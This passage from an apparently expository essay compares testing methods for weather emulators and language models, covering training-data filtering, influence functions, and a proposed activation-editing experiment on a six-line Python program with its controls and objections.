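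Sindlinger and colleagues also deleted the text that supported individual facts, mainly sentences that mention both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. Accuracy dropped by only 3 to 4 percentage points because gains partly offset the losses. The model trained on Wikipedia was right on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its text supported. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong, or 40%, but must have gained roughly 160 that the full model got wrong. One reason for the gains is that the test is multiple choice. With Warsaw gone from the training text, it no longer competes with Prague as an answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

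Retraining is expensive, so researchers would like to predict its result with a gradient. An influence function does this for a single training example $z$ and a test sentence $z'$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss, $\theta$ its weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The result approximates how the loss on $z'$ would change if the model had trained without $z$, much as an adjoint approximates the effect of changing one input number. Because Sindlinger and colleagues had filtered and retrained, they could check which sentences the estimates ranked highest. For sentences with "there are", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the share was at most 30%, while a keyword search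 found the right sentences every time. For facts learned from Wikipedia, the best estimate reached 26%. The gradient is therefore a useful guide, but it can't replace retraining.

The two fields differ most in how easily training data can be filtered. Sun and colleagues needed only one number from each weather map to decide whether to remove it. In text, a fact or a construction can appear in many forms, and indirect evidence for it may be everywhere. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) examines five constructions and finds only two with direct evidence that a filter could identify. Its filters removed 0.22% and 0.067% of sentences, while Sun and colleagues removed a quarter of their maps.

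The language studies also remove a whole construction from the training data, whereas Sun and colleagues removed only the strongest storms. To match their test more closely, an experimenter could train small models on arithmetic or code in which no number exceeds 100, then test them on larger numbers. Control models would be trained with an equal amount of data removed at random. To imitate the ocean-basin experiment, another set of models could be trained on data that includes large numbers in subtractions but never in additions.

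### A worked design with a six-line program

Code makes a good test subject because a computer can run the program and settle what every change should do. Consider this one:

```
a = 4
b = 15
c = 2 * a
d = b + 4
e = a * a
f = c + d
```

The experimenter adds a line such as `print(f)` and records what the model predicts the program will print, using a separate run for each variable. The experiment tests a mediation claim with a known right answer, namely that after reading the third line, the model holds the value of `c` at that position and its later computation reads the value from there.

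The value 8 appears nowhere in the text. To change it, the experimenter collects the activations at the end of the line that defines `c` in many other programs, some where `c` is 8 and some where it is 10, and averages each group. The programs should reach each value in different ways, such as `13 - 3`, `2 * 5` and `7 + 3` for 10, so that the averages carry information about `c` and as little as possible about `a`. The experimenter then adds the difference between the two averages at a middle layer, without changing the text.

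| Variable | No edit | Text changed to `a = 5` | `c` set to 10 | `c = 10` treated as a clue about `a` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| `b` | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| `c` | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| `d` | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| `e` | 16 | 25 | 16 | 25 |
| `f` | 27 | 29 | 29 | 29 |

Setting `c` should change only `c` and `f`. The variables `b` and `d` don't depend on `c`, so they correspond to distant weather in the weather-model tests. The variable `e` is the most useful because it distinguishes intervention from observation. Someone who observed that `c` is 10 would infer that `a` is 5 and `e` is 25, but someone who set `c` to 10 would expect `e` to stay at 16. The last two columns show this difference, which `f` alone would not reveal.

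Next, the experimenter varies the size and sign of the edit. Setting `c` to 6, 7, 9 or 10 should change `f` by −2, −1, +1 or +2. Then the experimenter replaces the last line with `f = d - c`, so raising `c` from 8 to 10 should now lower `f` from 11 to 9. An edit that only makes larger numbers more likely would pass the original version but fail this one. Shih and colleagues used the same kind of check when they changed the next move after editing a state.

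Several controls are needed:

- The same change made in the text, with `c = 10` in place of `c = 2 * a`. If the model gets this wrong, it can't do the task and the activation edit can't be interpreted.
- A random direction of the same length, added at the same place.
- The same edit at the end of another line, such as the one that defines `b`.
- An activation copied from one real program in which `c` is 10 but the last line gives a different `f`. The model should use the current last line and not the other program's answer.

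The experimenter chooses the layer using one set of programs, with fresh names and numbers, and measures the result on another. The edit is kept the same size as the natural difference between the two averages.

The score should count a program as correct only if the model gets all six answers right. If a model gets each answer right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all six right only 53% of the time, so a high average can hide an incoherent state.

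Several results would count against the claim. If `e` changes to 25, either the edit carried information about `a` or the model treats the new value as a clue. If `f` rises in both versions of the last line, the edit changes the output without changing a variable. If `b` or `d` changes, the edit does general damage. If the effect appears only when the edit is many times its natural size, the model probably doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs.

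If the edit had no effect, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might not compute `c` until someone asks for `f`, so there would be no value of `c` to edit at the third line. That would refute the claim about the position without showing that the model can't follow the program. Shih and colleagues' results make this outcome likely, because their edits worked only in models trained to write down each intermediate state. A second version of the design would therefore add the value as a comment, `c = 2 * a  # 8`, and edit the activation at the 8.

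### Objections to the transfer

Tokens are discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly the way a temperature can be raised by a tenth of a degree. This limits tests that use gradients with respect to the input more than it limits finite tests. The gradient at a token's vector describes changes toward points that no token occupies, so even a correct value there has no meaning in the text. In a finite test, as `a` goes from 4 to 5 to 6, `e` goes from 16 to 25 to 36, so the correct response and its curvature are both known without any small changes. The output can also be continuous. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the number $k$, then $J = \sum_k k\,p_k$ changes smoothly and can serve as the forecast quantity.

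A more serious difficulty is that a changed sentence usually has no single right continuation. This affects even the benchmark for ripple effects, where Cohen and colleagues mention that moving the footballer Lionel Messi to another team may change his league and his country of residence. The new team determines his league but only makes a change of country likely. Their example of giving Prince a new brother is even less clear. In one place, they use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should stay the same, but in another they give a rule that would replace her with the new brother's mother. Both readings are sensible, and the edit doesn't determine which is right.

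Weather and text can both continue in several ways from the same starting point. Weather researchers handle this by comparing distributions of forecasts, for instance from ICON's ensembles. For open text, no model supplies the correct distribution, but experimenters can still test consequences that hold in every reading. For example, if a shop in a story closes at noon, nobody can buy bread there at three. Such tests cover only the part of the model's behaviour that rules determine, so many outputs remain untested.

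Language also lacks a theory of small disturbances. In the atmosphere, such a theory predicts what the response to a heated patch will look like and how far it will have spread by a given time, even for patches nobody has tried. A program's rules give the correct answers only for that program. So a test on code can establish that a model responds correctly to the edits in the test set, but extending the result to other subjects is guesswork. A model could handle variables in Python well and the motives of characters in a story badly. The lack of a theory doesn't invalidate the individual tests. A comparison with ICON at several perturbation sizes revealed the missing butterfly effect, and it would have worked without any theory of why tiny errors grow.

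Finally, the reference in weather tests is itself a model with errors. When researchers compare an ERA5-trained emulator with physics-based models that disagree among themselves, a mismatch can come from errors in the reference. Sun and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing whether the network could predict storms as they appear in ERA5. Because ERA5's strongest storms are weaker than real ones, they defined Category 5 by ERA5's own pressures. The tests on Chen and colleagues' heated fluid and on the emulators trained on EAMv3 avoid more of the problem, because the same model produced both the training data and the reference answer.

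Language models can sometimes be tested against a more reliable reference than weather models can. A Python interpreter defines what a program prints, but no weather model has that status for the atmosphere. This advantage disappears outside such closed domains. Cohen and colleagues took their correct answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts that they acknowledge may be incomplete or out of date, so a mismatch may come from an error in the reference, as it can with weather models.
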